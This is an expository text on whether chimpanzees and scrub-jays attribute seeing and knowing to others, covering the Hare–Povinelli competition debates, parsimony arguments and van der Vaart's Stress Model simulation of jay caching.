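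Hare et al. (2002), in *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see*, ran the contest with capuchins, and the subordinates again preferred the hidden food. The subordinates then got a head start and had to choose before the dominant came in. Krachun and Call (2009) report that the capuchin tests gave no support for perspective-taking, and that marmosets also preferred hidden food without understanding what barriers do. The head start removes the dominant's movements as a cue, and so separates chimpanzees from capuchins, but it does not remove the line between the dominant's eyes and the food.

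Huber and Lonardo (2023), in *Canine perspective-taking*, describe a test on dogs that removed even more behavioural cues. One person hid food while two others looked on in exactly the same way, but only one of the two stood where the hiding was visible. Both then pointed to a container. From the first trial, the dogs preferred the advice of the person who could have seen the hiding. They cannot have relied on a difference in behaviour, but they could have relied on where each person stood and which way each was facing.

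### Begging from people who cannot see

The strongest evidence against the mentalistic reading came from Povinelli's own laboratory. In 1996 he and Timothy Eddy published a long series of experiments in which seven young chimpanzees begged for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them, by reaching through one of two holes in a clear plastic wall. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should beg from the person who can see it.

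The chimpanzees chose correctly from the start when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. They chose at random when both people faced forward and one had a bucket over her head, and when both had their backs turned and one looked over her shoulder. They also begged from people with blindfolds over their eyes. They improved on these harder problems only after dozens of rewarded trials. Povinelli's group concluded that the chimpanzees had learned rules in order of importance: choose a person whose front is towards you, then one whose face is visible, then one whose eyes are visible.

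Similarly, in an earlier Povinelli experiment from 1990, chimpanzees came to prefer the advice of a person who had watched food being hidden over that of a person who had been out of the room, but only after many trials with feedback. Povinelli and his colleagues could not repeat the result with another group of chimpanzees in 1994.

Hare and colleagues reply that both tasks are unnatural, because chimpanzees do not expect others to help them get food that one animal can keep for itself. This is more convincing for taking advice than for begging, since captive apes beg from their keepers. An animal may also understand seeing but fail to use that understanding in an odd situation. But the chimpanzees' errors followed a pattern. They responded to the direction of the body and ignored the eyes, as the proposed rule predicts, and this is hard to explain if they were considering who could see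 them.

### The contest repeated

Povinelli also repeated the competition experiments. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees, six of which served as subordinates. When a subordinate got only one piece of fruit, it was usually the hidden one, as in the original. But Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli point out that this proves little, because the dominant comes in and takes the visible piece, leaving only the hidden one. The better measure is which piece the subordinate reaches for before the dominant enters.

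The effect did not appear on that measure. In the first full repeat of the barrier test, four pairings favoured the hidden piece, eight favoured the visible piece and seven favoured neither. Two further experiments changed the barriers and doors but did not produce a reliable preference either.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also tested a rule they called peripheral feeding. A low-ranking chimpanzee may learn to avoid food in the open and to eat beside walls and other objects, where it meets less trouble. This rule predicts that food beside a barrier will attract the subordinate even if the barrier hides nothing. In one experiment, the researchers turned the barrier sideways so that both the subordinate and the dominant chimpanzee could see the food next to it. Five of the six subordinates tended to prefer that food, a trend just short of statistical significance, but they showed no reliable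 preference for food that the barrier hid. The trend disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. The last experiment used only one piece of fruit, and the subordinates took about as long to move it when a barrier hid it (74 seconds on average) as when it lay in the open (80 seconds). Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concluded that their results supported neither perspective-taking nor peripheral feeding.

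Peripheral feeding cannot explain the 2001 results. The fruit in those experiments always lay behind a bag, but the subordinates' choices varied with what the dominant had seen, as Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli acknowledge.

Several differences between the laboratories could explain the conflict. The repeat used a smaller space and put the two pieces of fruit closer together, partly because an early draft of the 2000 paper gave the wrong distance. Hare's team scored which way the subordinate was heading when it was halfway to the food, and the two experimenters agreed on the score without video. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli scored the first reach from live observation and checked it against video, because their chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece of fruit on their way to the rival's door. Six animals are also too few to rule out a modest preference. Later contests found that chimpanzees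 do prefer the hidden piece in some layouts of the testing space but not others, perhaps because the layout changes how intense the competition is. So the effect is probably real, but it depends on conditions neither laboratory had identified at the time.

### The logical problem

In 2003 the two camps made their cases in the same journal. In *Chimpanzees understand psychological states*, Tomasello, Call and Hare claimed that chimpanzees understand some of what others see and have seen, though they lack a humanlike theory of mind. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that the competition experiments could not show even this, whatever their results. Derek Penn and Povinelli extended the argument in 2007, and philosophers now call it the logical problem.

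1. An animal cannot perceive what another sees or knows. It has to infer this from observable cues, such as the direction of the other's eyes, a barrier in the way, or the other's presence when the food was hidden.
2. To use the inference, the animal must also expect something of those who see or know, for example that a rival who has seen the food will go to it.
3. An animal that has picked up the cues and the behaviour that follows them can link the two directly, and leave out the step about seeing.
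4. The direct link and the longer route through seeing lead to the same choice in any experiment that uses cues of this kind.
5. An experiment is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the two predict different results.

Experiments of this kind therefore cannot show that an animal attributes seeing. Povinelli and his colleagues accept that a chimpanzee can sort behaviour into abstract categories and reason about them in new situations. On their account, it lacks only the idea that something unobservable lies behind the behaviour.

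Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reject step 3. An animal can link a cue to a behaviour only if evolution supplied the link or the animal has had the right experience, and they object that there is rarely any evidence of that experience. Explaining each new result with another rule fitted to that result is ad hoc. Call and Tomasello add that rules derived from watching others work only in the same or very similar situations, while an animal that understands what another is trying to do can predict the other's behaviour in new ones.

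This reply works well against narrow rules. The chimpanzees are very unlikely to have learned what to do when an experimenter replaces one rival with another after the fruit has gone behind a bag. The reply is weaker against a broad rule about lines of gaze, because chimpanzees spend their lives watching where others look and what they do next. Whether a situation is new also depends on how one describes it. The transparent barrier was new to the chimpanzees, but they had surely met obstacles that do not block the view, such as the wire mesh of a cage.

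Tomasello and Call have some advantage because of timing. Hare and colleagues used the hypothesis that chimpanzees track what others have seen to predict the 2001 results before running the first two experiments, whereas the critics lengthened their rule afterwards. A hypothesis deserves more credit for a result it predicted than for one it was later adjusted to fit. But once the critics have stated the longer rule, it also makes predictions about the next experiment, so the advantage disappears.

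The philosopher Marta Halina (2015) objects to step 5 and to Povinelli's use of it. She identifies the logical problem as a case of the theoretician's dilemma, an old puzzle in the philosophy of science. Any theory that connects observations through something unobservable can in principle be replaced by a list of direct connections between the observations. A physicist could replace talk of electrons with a long list of which instrument readings follow which. Physicists don't doubt electrons for this reason, and Halina sees no reason why psychologists should have to solve the puzzle before they can have evidence of mindreading in animals. Her comparison shows that the mere possibility of a direct link is a weak objection. It does not answer a critic who has written down a specific rule that a chimpanzee could plausibly have learned.

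Cecilia Heyes and the philosopher Robert Lurz accept the argument as a criticism of the experiments done so far, but deny that step 4 holds for every possible experiment. Heyes recommends replacing the other animal with an inanimate object that gives the same cues. If the subject responds in the same way, the cues alone may be enough to explain the response. She also favours tests in which the subject learns about a new cue only through its own experience, such as the goggles test she proposed in 1998. Lurz suggests tests in which things look different from how they are. Suppose a rival sees a small grape through a lens that makes it look large. A subject that understands how things look to others should expect the rival to prefer that grape, but a subject following a rule about lines of gaze has no reason to, because the rival's line of gaze to the grape is clear with or without the lens.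 Povinelli and Vonk themselves endorsed a version of the goggles test, so they too thought the right experiment could tell the two kinds of animal apart.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner questions step 3's assumption that there is a clear difference between a chimpanzee that represents seeing and one that represents only the line of gaze. Every representation of something in the world depends on more immediate evidence, so a sceptic can always say that it represents only the evidence. When a frog snaps at a fly, for example, its visual system may be representing a fly or just a small dark moving spot. In 2014 Buckner argued that Lurz's tests have the same problem, because a critic can treat the food's appearance as another observable cue. He concluded that the two camps disagree about what it takes to represent something at all, and that no experiment will settle the matter until they say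 what they mean by representation.

Buckner's point explains why the dispute has lasted so long. In a contest, the long rule about present and past lines of gaze does nearly everything for a chimpanzee that a notion of seeing would do. If representing seeing consists in tracking who has had access to what and predicting behaviour from it, a chimpanzee that follows this rule already has a simple notion of seeing. Povinelli also requires the animal to treat seeing as an inner state that causes the behaviour.

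### Morgan's canon

If experiments cannot distinguish mindreading from behavioural rules, simplicity may still favour one of them. People who doubt that animals read minds often appeal to Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894. Under this principle, researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it.

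Morgan illustrated the principle with his fox terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched Tony push his head through the railings at various points until he happened to lift the latch, and Tony took weeks to do it smoothly. A visitor who had not seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches. The lower explanation was better because Morgan had evidence for it. He later added that the canon allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

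Morgan based his canon on evolution, not simplicity, though many writers use it as a principle of simplicity. He believed that higher mental faculties evolve from lower ones, so any animal with the higher faculties also has the lower, while many have only the lower. He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour is often that it reasons as a person would, and he warned that simplicity does not guarantee truth.

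Applying the canon to chimpanzees requires ranking one of the two faculties below the other, and it is not obvious that either is lower. A rule about whether this rival had a clear line to the food when it last moved requires memory for individuals, places and times, and a grasp of how objects block a line. Nobody has shown that this is lower on any scale than a rough notion of having seen. The philosopher Elliott Sober adds that denying an animal a capacity it has is as much an error as crediting it with one it lacks, so a standing preference for the lower explanation itself needs a justification. In a 2008 paper, Simon Fitzpatrick recommended dropping the canon and accepting whichever explanation the evidence supports, or suspending judgement when it supports neither. By that standard the canon adds nothing in Tony's case, since Morgan's observations of how the dog learned were enough to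 support his explanation.

### Counting the links

Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who studies primates, used simplicity to argue for mindreading. His argument relies on the idea of an intervening variable, which psychologists had long applied to states such as thirst. A rat that has gone without water, eaten dry food or been injected with salt solution may drink more, press a lever faster for water or tolerate bitter water. A researcher can connect the three causes directly to the three effects with nine links, or connect them through thirst with six, three leading into it and three leading out.

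The same count works for seeing. Suppose a chimpanzee can tell from four cues that another cannot see: an opaque barrier, a closed door, a turned back and a covered face. Suppose it responds to each cue by taking contested food, approaching food without hiding, and no longer using silent gestures. Hare et al. (2006) found that chimpanzees do hide their approach to food from a competitor, and Call reports that young chimpanzees use visual gestures mainly when the recipient is looking at them. If each cue has its own link to each response, the chimpanzee needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. If every cue feeds into one state, "it cannot see", and every response depends on that state, it needs 4 + 3 = 7.

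With m cues and n responses, direct rules need m × n links, while an intervening variable needs m + n. The difference grows quickly, so ten cues and five responses need 50 direct links but only 15 through an intervening variable. Two cues and two responses need four links either way, and with a single response the intervening variable needs one more link than direct rules do. The contest experiments vary the cues a great deal but measure essentially one response, whether the subordinate goes for the food, so taken alone they give no reason to prefer the intervening variable. The argument from simplicity also needs results from gestures, gaze-following and concealment. Krupenye and Call summarise it by saying that many researchers find one mindreading mechanism more parsimonious than the diverse set of rules that would otherwise be necessary.

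The two arrangements also make different predictions. If all influence passes through one state, and the strengths of the links multiply along the way, a cue that has twice the effect of another on one response must have twice the effect on every response, whereas twelve separate links can have any strengths. A single state also makes a new cue much easier to learn. A chimpanzee that discovers in one situation that a strange object blocks the view should at once behave appropriately in the other two, whereas a chimpanzee with separate links would have to learn each one. The begging results fit separate links better. An opaque barrier in front of the food changed what the chimpanzees did in a contest, but an opaque bucket over a person's head did not change whom they asked for food.

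Even strong evidence for a single state would not show that the state is a concept of seeing. A rat can be thirsty without having a concept of thirst. A subordinate chimpanzee might combine all the cues in a contest into one state that amounts to "this food is safe to take". That state concerns the food, not the rival's mind, and would save as many links as a concept of seeing. It would not explain why the same animal uses fewer silent gestures to a friend whose back is turned. A state that amounts to "there is a clear line from its eyes to this" would explain both behaviours, but it is the same line of gaze that the critics propose. Call himself accepts that chimpanzees combine cues into general knowledge about what others see, but does not credit them with insight into what seeing is like.

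### Simple in what respect?

Both sides claim simplicity because they measure it differently. Whiten considers how simple the mechanism is, while Povinelli and his colleagues count the abilities that each hypothesis has to assume. Both sides agree that chimpanzees notice regularities in behaviour, since a mindreading chimpanzee needs those regularities to work out what others see. The mindreading hypothesis therefore assumes everything that the rule hypothesis does, plus an ability to attribute mental states, which is unnecessary if it makes no difference to what the animal does.

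Simplicity can also be measured by how much an animal must learn or inherit. Twelve separate links require twelve sets of experiences or twelve innate tendencies, which is the problem Tomasello and Call raise when they complain about ad hoc rules. But a chimpanzee would also have to inherit the concept of seeing or build it from experience, and few advocates of mindreading have described how.

Humans and chimpanzees share a recent ancestor, so when they behave alike, it takes fewer evolutionary changes to suppose that the same mechanism produces the behaviour in both. Sober has examined this reasoning, which biologists call cladistic parsimony. It favours mindreading in chimpanzees if mindreading produces the behaviour in humans. Povinelli doubts that it usually does. He suggests that humans inherited an older mechanism for responding to behaviour, still rely on it much of the time, and later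 acquired the ability to describe the result in terms of minds. On this view, the mechanism that humans and chimpanzees share is the behavioural one.

Fitzpatrick concludes from disputes like this that an appeal to simplicity usually stands in for a more specific claim, such as one about what chimpanzees have had the chance to learn or how brains evolve. Researchers can test such claims, and he thinks they should argue about them directly.

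Sober gives Whiten's count a more exact justification. Of two models that fit the existing data about equally well, the less flexible one tends to predict new data better. On this approach, the advantage of seven links over twelve is predictive accuracy, and it depends on having data on all the cues and responses.

Hayley Clatterbuck argued in 2015 that this still does not answer Povinelli, and proposed applying the same reasoning to the chimpanzee's own model of other chimpanzees. A chimpanzee also has to predict new cases from limited experience. If it keeps a separate link for every cue and response, it will learn slowly and mistake coincidences for regularities, whereas grouping the cues under one state lets it use everything it has seen. The extra step through a mental state would then be worth having even though every prediction could, in principle, come from a direct link. A chimpanzee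 with such a model should also need less experience than a rule-follower to predict what others will do, so the difference would show in behaviour.

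## Can a simulated bird that attributes no mental states behave like a scrub-jay?

Critics of the mindreading explanation can account for nearly every scrub-jay result with a behavioural rule, but they usually need a new rule for each one. Elske van der Vaart, a doctoral student in artificial intelligence and theoretical biology at the University of Groningen, looked for one mechanism that would produce several of the results. With her supervisors, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk, she wrote a program in which a simulated bird buries and recovers worms, and tested it on two of the Clayton group's experiments. Other researchers call the 2012 version the Stress Model.

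### How a watcher could confuse a jay

In the model, an onlooker makes the bird stressed, and stress makes it want to cache more. It may therefore dig up a worm it has just buried and bury it somewhere else, possibly more than once. Each burial leaves a memory, which remains after the bird moves the worm. A few hours later, alone with the tray, the bird remembers more burial sites than there are worms in the tray. It searches some of the emptied sites, finds nothing and becomes stressed again, this time because its food seems to be missing. This stress also makes it want to cache, so it re-caches some of the worms it does find.

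A bird that caches alone usually finds its worms where it remembers them, so it has little reason to re-cache. An experimenter who saw only the afternoon session would see a bird move food that another bird had watched it hide, as if to mislead a thief. On this account, the jay itself is "the one really confused by all the moving", according to *Hiding behaviour of the scrub jay* (2012), a University of Groningen press release about the work.

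The evidence that stress makes birds cache more is indirect. Van der Vaart and colleagues cite studies in which birds cached more when their habitat was poor or their body weight was low, and a 2003 experiment in which Vladimir Pravosudov found that long-term, moderately raised levels of the stress hormone corticosterone increased caching. These effects come from lasting hardship, but the model needs stress to act within a fifteen-minute session. Pravosudov also found that the hormone improved the birds' spatial memory. This does not directly contradict the model, since the simulated bird makes errors because it caches too often, not because stress damages its memory. But it makes it less plausible that a stressed jay would lose track of its food.

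The researchers also point out that scrub-jays often cache more when another bird is watching, which they interpret as a sign of stress. Most other corvids cache less when watched, and Eurasian jays have done both. Clary and Kelly, who studied Clark's nutcrackers, suggested that scrub-jays are more social and may treat caching as a cooperative task. Van der Vaart and colleagues reply that a cooperating bird would have no reason to hide its food far from the others. They propose that a bird living in company cannot always wait until it is alone, so it stores extra food to make up for what it will lose. If that is right, watched jays might cache more without being stressed, so the observation only weakly supports the model's main assumption.

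### The memory behind the bird

Van der Vaart, Hemelrijk and Verbrugge built the simulated bird's memory before simulating any social behaviour, and tested it on experiments in which no other bird was watching. *Learning Where (Not) To Cache* (2009) simulated three experiments that de Kort and colleagues had published in 2007.

In the first experiment, ten jays cached worms in two trays on four occasions. The experimenters always returned one tray empty and the other full of fresh worms, and the jays came to cache mostly in the tray that was returned full. In the second, eight jays could cache only in tray A because a lid covered tray B. Some then found their worms where they had left them, and others found them in tray B. When both trays were open for caching, the first group preferred A and the second seemed to lean towards B, though not significantly. In the third, four jays cached in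 tray A and later found all their worms in tray B, with A and a third tray, C, empty. Afterwards they cached equally in B and C, and less in A.

De Kort and colleagues explained these results by punishment. On their account, a jay that finds a worm missing remembers burying it there, is frustrated, and avoids the place in future. The simulated bird had to learn from reward as well, because punishment cannot explain why, in the second experiment, the jays that found their worms in place preferred tray A although they had never lost any. It also had to ignore searches in places where it could not recall burying a worm. None of the versions that learned only from reward, only from punishment or from every search matched all three experiments.

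A good fit proves little unless the model could also have failed. Van der Vaart and colleagues tried 729 combinations of the numbers that control forgetting, random error and recall. In 565 of them, the simulated birds preferred the same trays as the live jays by a margin of at least 20 per cent. In the other 164, they learned slowly or not at all, because they could seldom recall burying anything. In the first experiment, no combination produced birds that learned to prefer the tray where worms disappeared. The memory model therefore makes a definite prediction about learning, although it rests on data from groups of four to ten birds.

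The same approach worked for another species in *Memory in Clark's Nutcrackers*, which simulates three laboratory experiments on that bird's caching and recovery. Van der Vaart's talk *Visual Perspective Taking in Corvids* extended the memory model to an experiment in which scrub-jays watch another bird steal from their caches. The Stress Model keeps the memory component and adds the effects of an onlooker.

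### Six equations

For each hollow in a tray, the program can store three kinds of memory: that the bird buried a worm there, that it found a worm there, and that it searched there and found nothing. If the same thing happens again at the same hollow, the program strengthens the existing memory. A memory's strength is called its activation, a term from ACT-R, a computational model of human thought that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed.

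| Quantity | Equation | Effect on the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of a memory | A = t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … | Frequent and recent events leave stronger memories |
| Inhibition of return | I = −(A₁ + A₂ + …) | The bird avoids sites it has already used for the same purpose |
| Noise | n × ln((1 − r)/r) | The bird makes random errors |
| Cache attractiveness | C = O + I + noise | The bird buries its worm at the site with the highest C |
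| Recovery attractiveness | R = F + I + noise | The bird searches the site with the highest R |
| Safety risk | S = Aᵤ/(Aᵤ + Aₛ) | The bird re-caches a worm if S is above a threshold |

In the first equation, each t is the time since one occurrence of the event, and d sets how fast the memory fades. The program counts one time step for each burial or search. With d at 0.2, a single burial 20 steps ago has an activation of 20⁻⁰·² = 0.55. If the bird buried worms at the same site 10 and 20 steps ago, the activation is 0.63 + 0.55 = 1.18. ACT-R takes the logarithm of this sum. Van der Vaart's version leaves the logarithm out, which keeps every activation positive.

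The hours between the two sessions do not affect how much the simulated bird forgets. The researchers justify this by noting that live scrub-jays become less accurate only after several days.

Inhibition of return sums the activations of past events of the relevant kind at a site and makes the total negative. When the simulated bird is caching, its memories of burying worms at a site make it less likely to bury more there, so it spreads its worms around the tray. When it is recovering food, its memories of searching a site make it less likely to search there again.

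Noise depends on n, which sets how large the noise tends to be, and on r, a new random number between 0 and 1 that the program draws for each site at each decision. When n is 0.3, an r of 0.5 gives no noise, an r of 0.1 adds 0.66 to the site's score, and an r of 0.9 subtracts 0.66.

The cache attractiveness of a site also includes onlooker aversion, O, which is negative for sites close to another bird and otherwise zero. Onlooker aversion is the only rule in the model that the researchers assume the bird learned before the experiment. Recovery attractiveness instead includes F, the activation of the bird's memory of burying a worm at that site, so the bird tends to look where it remembers putting food.

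The noise is large compared with these memories. A site where the bird buried a worm 20 steps ago has an F of 0.55, and a site it has never used has an F of zero. With the published settings, any given unused site will still score higher than the used one a little more than one time in five. The trays have many unused sites, so even a simulated bird that cached alone will sometimes search in the wrong place.

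The last equation applies when the bird finds a worm. Aᵤ is the total activation of its memories of unsuccessful searches in that tray, and Aₛ is the total for successful ones. Both totals include only searches at sites where the bird had cached, or right next to them, because the group had earlier found that jays probably do not learn from searching places where they had put nothing.

### One decision by hand

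Suppose the bird has just dug up a worm. In the same tray, it made failed searches four and ten steps ago and found another worm three steps ago. The failures have activations of 4⁻⁰·² = 0.76 and 10⁻⁰·² = 0.63, which add up to about 1.4. The success has an activation of 3⁻⁰·² = 0.8. The safety risk is therefore 1.4/(1.4 + 0.8) = 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the bird re-caches the worm.

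If the bird had also found a worm two steps ago, that success would add 0.87 to the denominator. The risk would fall to 1.4/3.07 = 0.46, below the threshold of 0.6, and the bird would not re-cache. At that threshold, the bird re-caches only when the failures in a tray weigh more than 1.5 times as much as the successes. The calculation uses no information about other birds, past or present.

### The eight settings

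The program needs eight numbers to run. Van der Vaart and colleagues treat five as fixed settings and three as adjustable parameters, though they chose most of the eight by comparing the simulated birds with live ones.

| Setting | Value | Meaning | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| oa_d | −1.25 | Aversion to sites near a dominant onlooker | To put about 25 per cent of caches in the near tray, as live jays did |
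| oa_s | −0.5 | Aversion to sites near a subordinate onlooker | For the same reason |
| cr_w | 0.6 | Chance of digging up a worm just buried while watched, experiment 1 | To match how often live jays re-cached while watched |
| cr_d | 0.8 | The same chance with a dominant onlooker, experiment 2 | On the assumption that dominant birds cause more stress |
| cr_s | 0.4 | The same chance with a subordinate onlooker, experiment 2 | On the assumption that subordinate birds cause less stress |
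| d | 0.2 | Speed of forgetting | To match the live jays' results |
| n | 0.3 | Size of random errors | To match the live jays' results |
| st | 0.6 | Safety risk above which the bird re-caches | To match the live jays' results |

When the chance of re-caching while watched was set to 0.6, the simulated birds moved their worms an average of 1.29 times during the caching session. Live jays averaged 1.2, so real birds do take the first step, re-caching in front of the watcher. The two averages are close because the researchers tuned the setting to match the live birds.

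Both aversion settings target a quarter of the caches in the near tray, but they differ, probably because of inhibition of return. A bird with a dominant onlooker keeps reburying its worms, so it uses up the attractive sites in the far tray sooner and needs a stronger aversion to stay there.

### The two simulated experiments

The researchers simulated the experiment in which jays cached in front of a watcher or in private, including its two-tray version, and the experiment with near and far trays and onlookers of different rank. They used the same values for forgetting, noise and the threshold throughout. They ran each experiment 100 times, with as many simulated birds as there had been live ones (seven in the first and nine in the second). For each run, they averaged the birds' results and measured how far they were from the live data. They did their statistical tests on the run whose distance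 from the live data was closest to the average distance.

| Comparison at recovery | Live jays | Simulated jays |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and private sessions | More re-caching after watched sessions (44 against 6 per cent at Davis) | More after watched sessions (V = 0, p = 0.03) |
| Watched and private trays, returned together | More from the watched tray (45 against 4 per cent) | More from the watched tray (V = 0, p = 0.02) |
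| Dominant onlooker, subordinate onlooker and private | Most after a dominant onlooker | The three conditions differed (Friedman test, χ² = 11.67, p < 0.01) |
| Dominant and subordinate onlooker | More after the dominant | More after the dominant (V = 28, p = 0.02) |
| Dominant onlooker and private | More after the dominant | More after the dominant (V = 0, p < 0.01) |
| Near and far trays after watched sessions | Apparently more from the near tray, but too few birds for a test | Proportionally more from the near tray |

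V, the Wilcoxon test statistic, is the sum of the ranks of the differences that go in one direction. A V of 0 means no bird went against the trend. The 28 in the fourth row is the sum of ranks 1 to 7, so seven of the nine simulated birds re-cached more after a dominant onlooker and the other two showed no difference.

These p-values have a narrower meaning than they would in an experiment on live birds, because a programmer can make almost any difference between two simulated conditions significant by simulating more birds. By simulating only as many birds as the original experiment used, the researchers showed that the effect in the model is large enough to appear in an experiment of that size. Their tests describe one typical run, so they do not show how often the simulated experiment would succeed.

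### What went in and what came out

For the caching session, the researchers directly programmed the simulated bird to re-cache on the spot when watched and to avoid the tray near the onlooker. They did not program it to treat watched and unwatched food differently at recovery. In that second session, the program has no information about the onlooker's presence, rank or distance, and it applies the same rule to every worm the bird finds. The morning's events affect the bird's later re-caching only through its memory of where it buried and found food.

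The result still follows more directly from the input than it may appear to. In the first experiment, the only difference between a watched and an unwatched bird is the setting cr_w. If it were zero, the two birds would run the same program on the same trays, and any difference between them would be chance. With cr_w at 0.6, the bird immediately digs up about 60 per cent of the worms it buries, so about 60 per cent of the burials it remembers are at sites it has emptied. The share is about 80 per cent with a dominant onlooker, about 40 per cent with a subordinate one, and zero in private.

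A bird that searched every site it remembered would therefore fail most after caching in front of a dominant bird, less after caching in front of a subordinate one, and least after caching alone. Forgetting and noise blur this pattern, but the order of the three conditions at recovery follows from the order the researchers assumed for caching. The model shows that, with a memory of this kind, a watcher can affect a bird's behaviour hours later even if the bird has no memory of the watcher.

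A real jay's memory may not work this way. The explanation requires the bird to go on treating a site as full after taking the worm out of it. A jay that updated its memory each time it moved a worm would not be confused, and Clayton's group has shown in other experiments that scrub-jays remember what they buried, where and when. Emery and Clayton also found that their jays needed about as many searches to find their first worm after watched sessions as after private ones. If more than half the sites that a watched jay remembered as full were empty, it should have needed noticeably more searches.

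The two-tray result also depends on the program calculating a separate safety risk for each tray, which makes the simulated bird re-cache mainly from the watched one. In everyday use, stress is a state of the whole animal, and a bird stressed by failing to find worms in one tray would presumably re-cache worms from both. Separate risks have some independent support, since de Kort's jays learned which of two trays lost its worms. But they leave the simulated bird with no general level of stress. In the caching session, stress is a fixed chance of digging up a worm, and in the recovery session it is the ratio of failed to successful searches in one tray. The program has no number that links the two.

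The claim that the Stress Model avoids ad hoc rules depends partly on how one counts its rules. Van der Vaart and colleagues say that the model has one previously learned rule, to cache far from other birds, and explains three patterns: the effects of a watcher, its rank and its distance. By a stricter count, the program has three links between what the bird can observe and what it does: it avoids caching near others, moves food when watched, and re-caches from trays where its searches have failed. That is one link for each pattern, which is not much of a saving. But these links differ in kind from the rules critics usually propose, because none was written to explain re-caching in private from a watched tray, and the researchers can test each one separately.

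The effect of distance, the least obvious of the three results, arises because the watched bird puts fewer worms in the near tray, so a larger share of its later searches there fail. In an invented example, the bird has made five failed searches in each tray, has found three worms in the near one and nine in the far one, and remembers all of these equally well. The risk is 5/8 = 0.63 for the near tray and 5/14 = 0.36 for the far one, so the bird re-caches the next worm from the near tray only. Re-caching from the riskier tray is a side effect of the learned rule about where to cache.

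### How much the settings matter

The model's eight parameters give a programmer a good deal of freedom to match a handful of results, most of which only concern which of two figures is larger. Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore reran the model with different values for forgetting, noise and the stress threshold, and checked which combinations still reproduced five patterns seen in the live birds. They report that the results depended only mildly on the exact values. They also published the program so that others can run the simulation with different settings.

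This check covers the bird's memory and its threshold but not the five fixed settings, which contain all the information about onlookers. It shows that the pattern at recovery does not depend on a favourable choice of forgetting rate. The values 0.8 and 0.4 imply that live jays re-cache twice as readily in front of a dominant bird as in front of a subordinate one, but the check does not show this. The researchers based those two values on an assumption about stress, and nobody had measured the difference.

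Some simplifications could also affect the outcome. The simulated bird keeps searching until it has recovered every worm, but live jays in these experiments recovered between 39 and 73 per cent. A live jay that stops early would probably have fewer failed searches, because it is likely to begin with the sites it remembers best. In some experiments, jays recovered a larger share of their watched caches than of their private ones. The simulated bird cannot show this difference because it always recovers everything. Van der Vaart and colleagues say that they had no theory of why jays cache or eat as much as they do, so they chose the simplest option.

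The program also does not let the bird recover a worm that it has re-cached during the recovery session. This fits the behaviour of live jays, which, when alone, put most re-cached worms outside the tray and move most of them only once.

### Results that need more rules

The model cannot produce several other scrub-jay results as it stands. To cover shaded trays and barriers, van der Vaart and colleagues would rephrase the learned rule as caching where the cacher has difficulty seeing onlookers. This small change would produce the extra re-caching from bright or visible trays in the same way as from near trays.

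The rephrased rule does not cover the 2009 experiment in which jays avoided noisy pebbles when another bird could hear but not see them. An onlooker that is out of sight is already as hard to see as it can be, so the rule would not make the bird prefer a quiet tray. The model would need a separate rule about sound, which would make it more like the lists of rules it was meant to replace.

The model needs a larger change to reproduce the experiment in which jays moved food from the tray that a particular observer had watched them fill. Even if the sight of that observer only revives the jay's stress, as the researchers suggest, the simulated bird would have to store which bird was present each time it buried food. This is the one piece of information that the original model worked without. A jay that remembers which bird watched which tray has most of the information it needs to represent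 what that bird knows.

The researchers explain the thief result by proposing that only jays that have stolen find a neighbour stressful. In the program, this would mean setting the chance of digging up a worm to zero for birds that have never stolen. That change is easy to make, but the model's most striking social result would then be an input, and the model would no longer explain it.

Van der Vaart and colleagues say that live jays may still reason about mental states. *A cognitive model of caching by corvids* (2013), the University of Groningen's summary of van der Vaart's doctoral thesis, concludes only that it is too early to credit corvids with a theory of mind. Van der Vaart told Audubon that a model "can never prove that something is as simple as it looks".

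### Other simulated jays

Spaans (2011), in *A spatial agent-based model of corvid caching behavior*, a student project at Groningen, tried to produce the caching patterns without theory of mind, from the layout of the birds' surroundings and social facilitation, the tendency of animals to do more of something when others are present. The simulated birds could not convincingly reproduce all the patterns. This failure makes the Stress Model's success a little more informative, because it shows that not every simple mechanism produces jay-like behaviour when implemented in a simulation.

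Simulated birds with theory of mind also behaved much like live ones in van Dalen's (2015) *Corvid Re-Caching with Theory of Mind*, a bachelor's thesis in artificial intelligence. The birds were based on simulation theory, the view that an individual understands others by imagining itself in their place, and van Dalen concluded that this theory is a plausible explanation of re-caching. The data from these experiments are therefore compatible with either a jay that considers another bird's point of view or a jay that is stressed and has lost track of its worms.

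Later modellers have used data from far more than two experiments. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* describes models of how jays remember and plan, and sets out the procedures of 28 published experiments in a formal language that a computer can run. A mechanism that fits one result can then be tested against the others. Van Dalen instead used the simulated mindreading birds to derive predictions for future experiments on real birds, as van der Vaart and colleagues had done with their stressed birds.

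## Did the simulated bird's predictions hold up?

The Stress Model reproduced published results, but its makers had tuned several of its settings to match them. Predicting results that nobody has looked for yet is harder. Van der Vaart and colleagues listed four predictions that experimenters could test in live jays.

| Prediction | Why the model makes it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
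| Jays that re-cache more at recovery also moved their worms more during the caching session | Moving worms while a rival watches is what confuses the bird's memory | Jays re-cache heavily at recovery although they moved little or nothing earlier |
| At recovery, jays start re-caching only after a number of failed searches | Only failed searches raise the safety risk | Jays re-cache the first worms they find, before any search has failed |
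| Jays re-cache a larger share of their worms from emptier trays | More searches fail in a tray that holds few worms | Jays that had to bury more worms in one tray than in another do not re-cache more from the emptier one |
| Any cause of stress increases re-caching, whether or not other birds are involved | Stress feeds a general urge to cache | Jays re-cache no more than usual after an experimenter has removed some of their worms |

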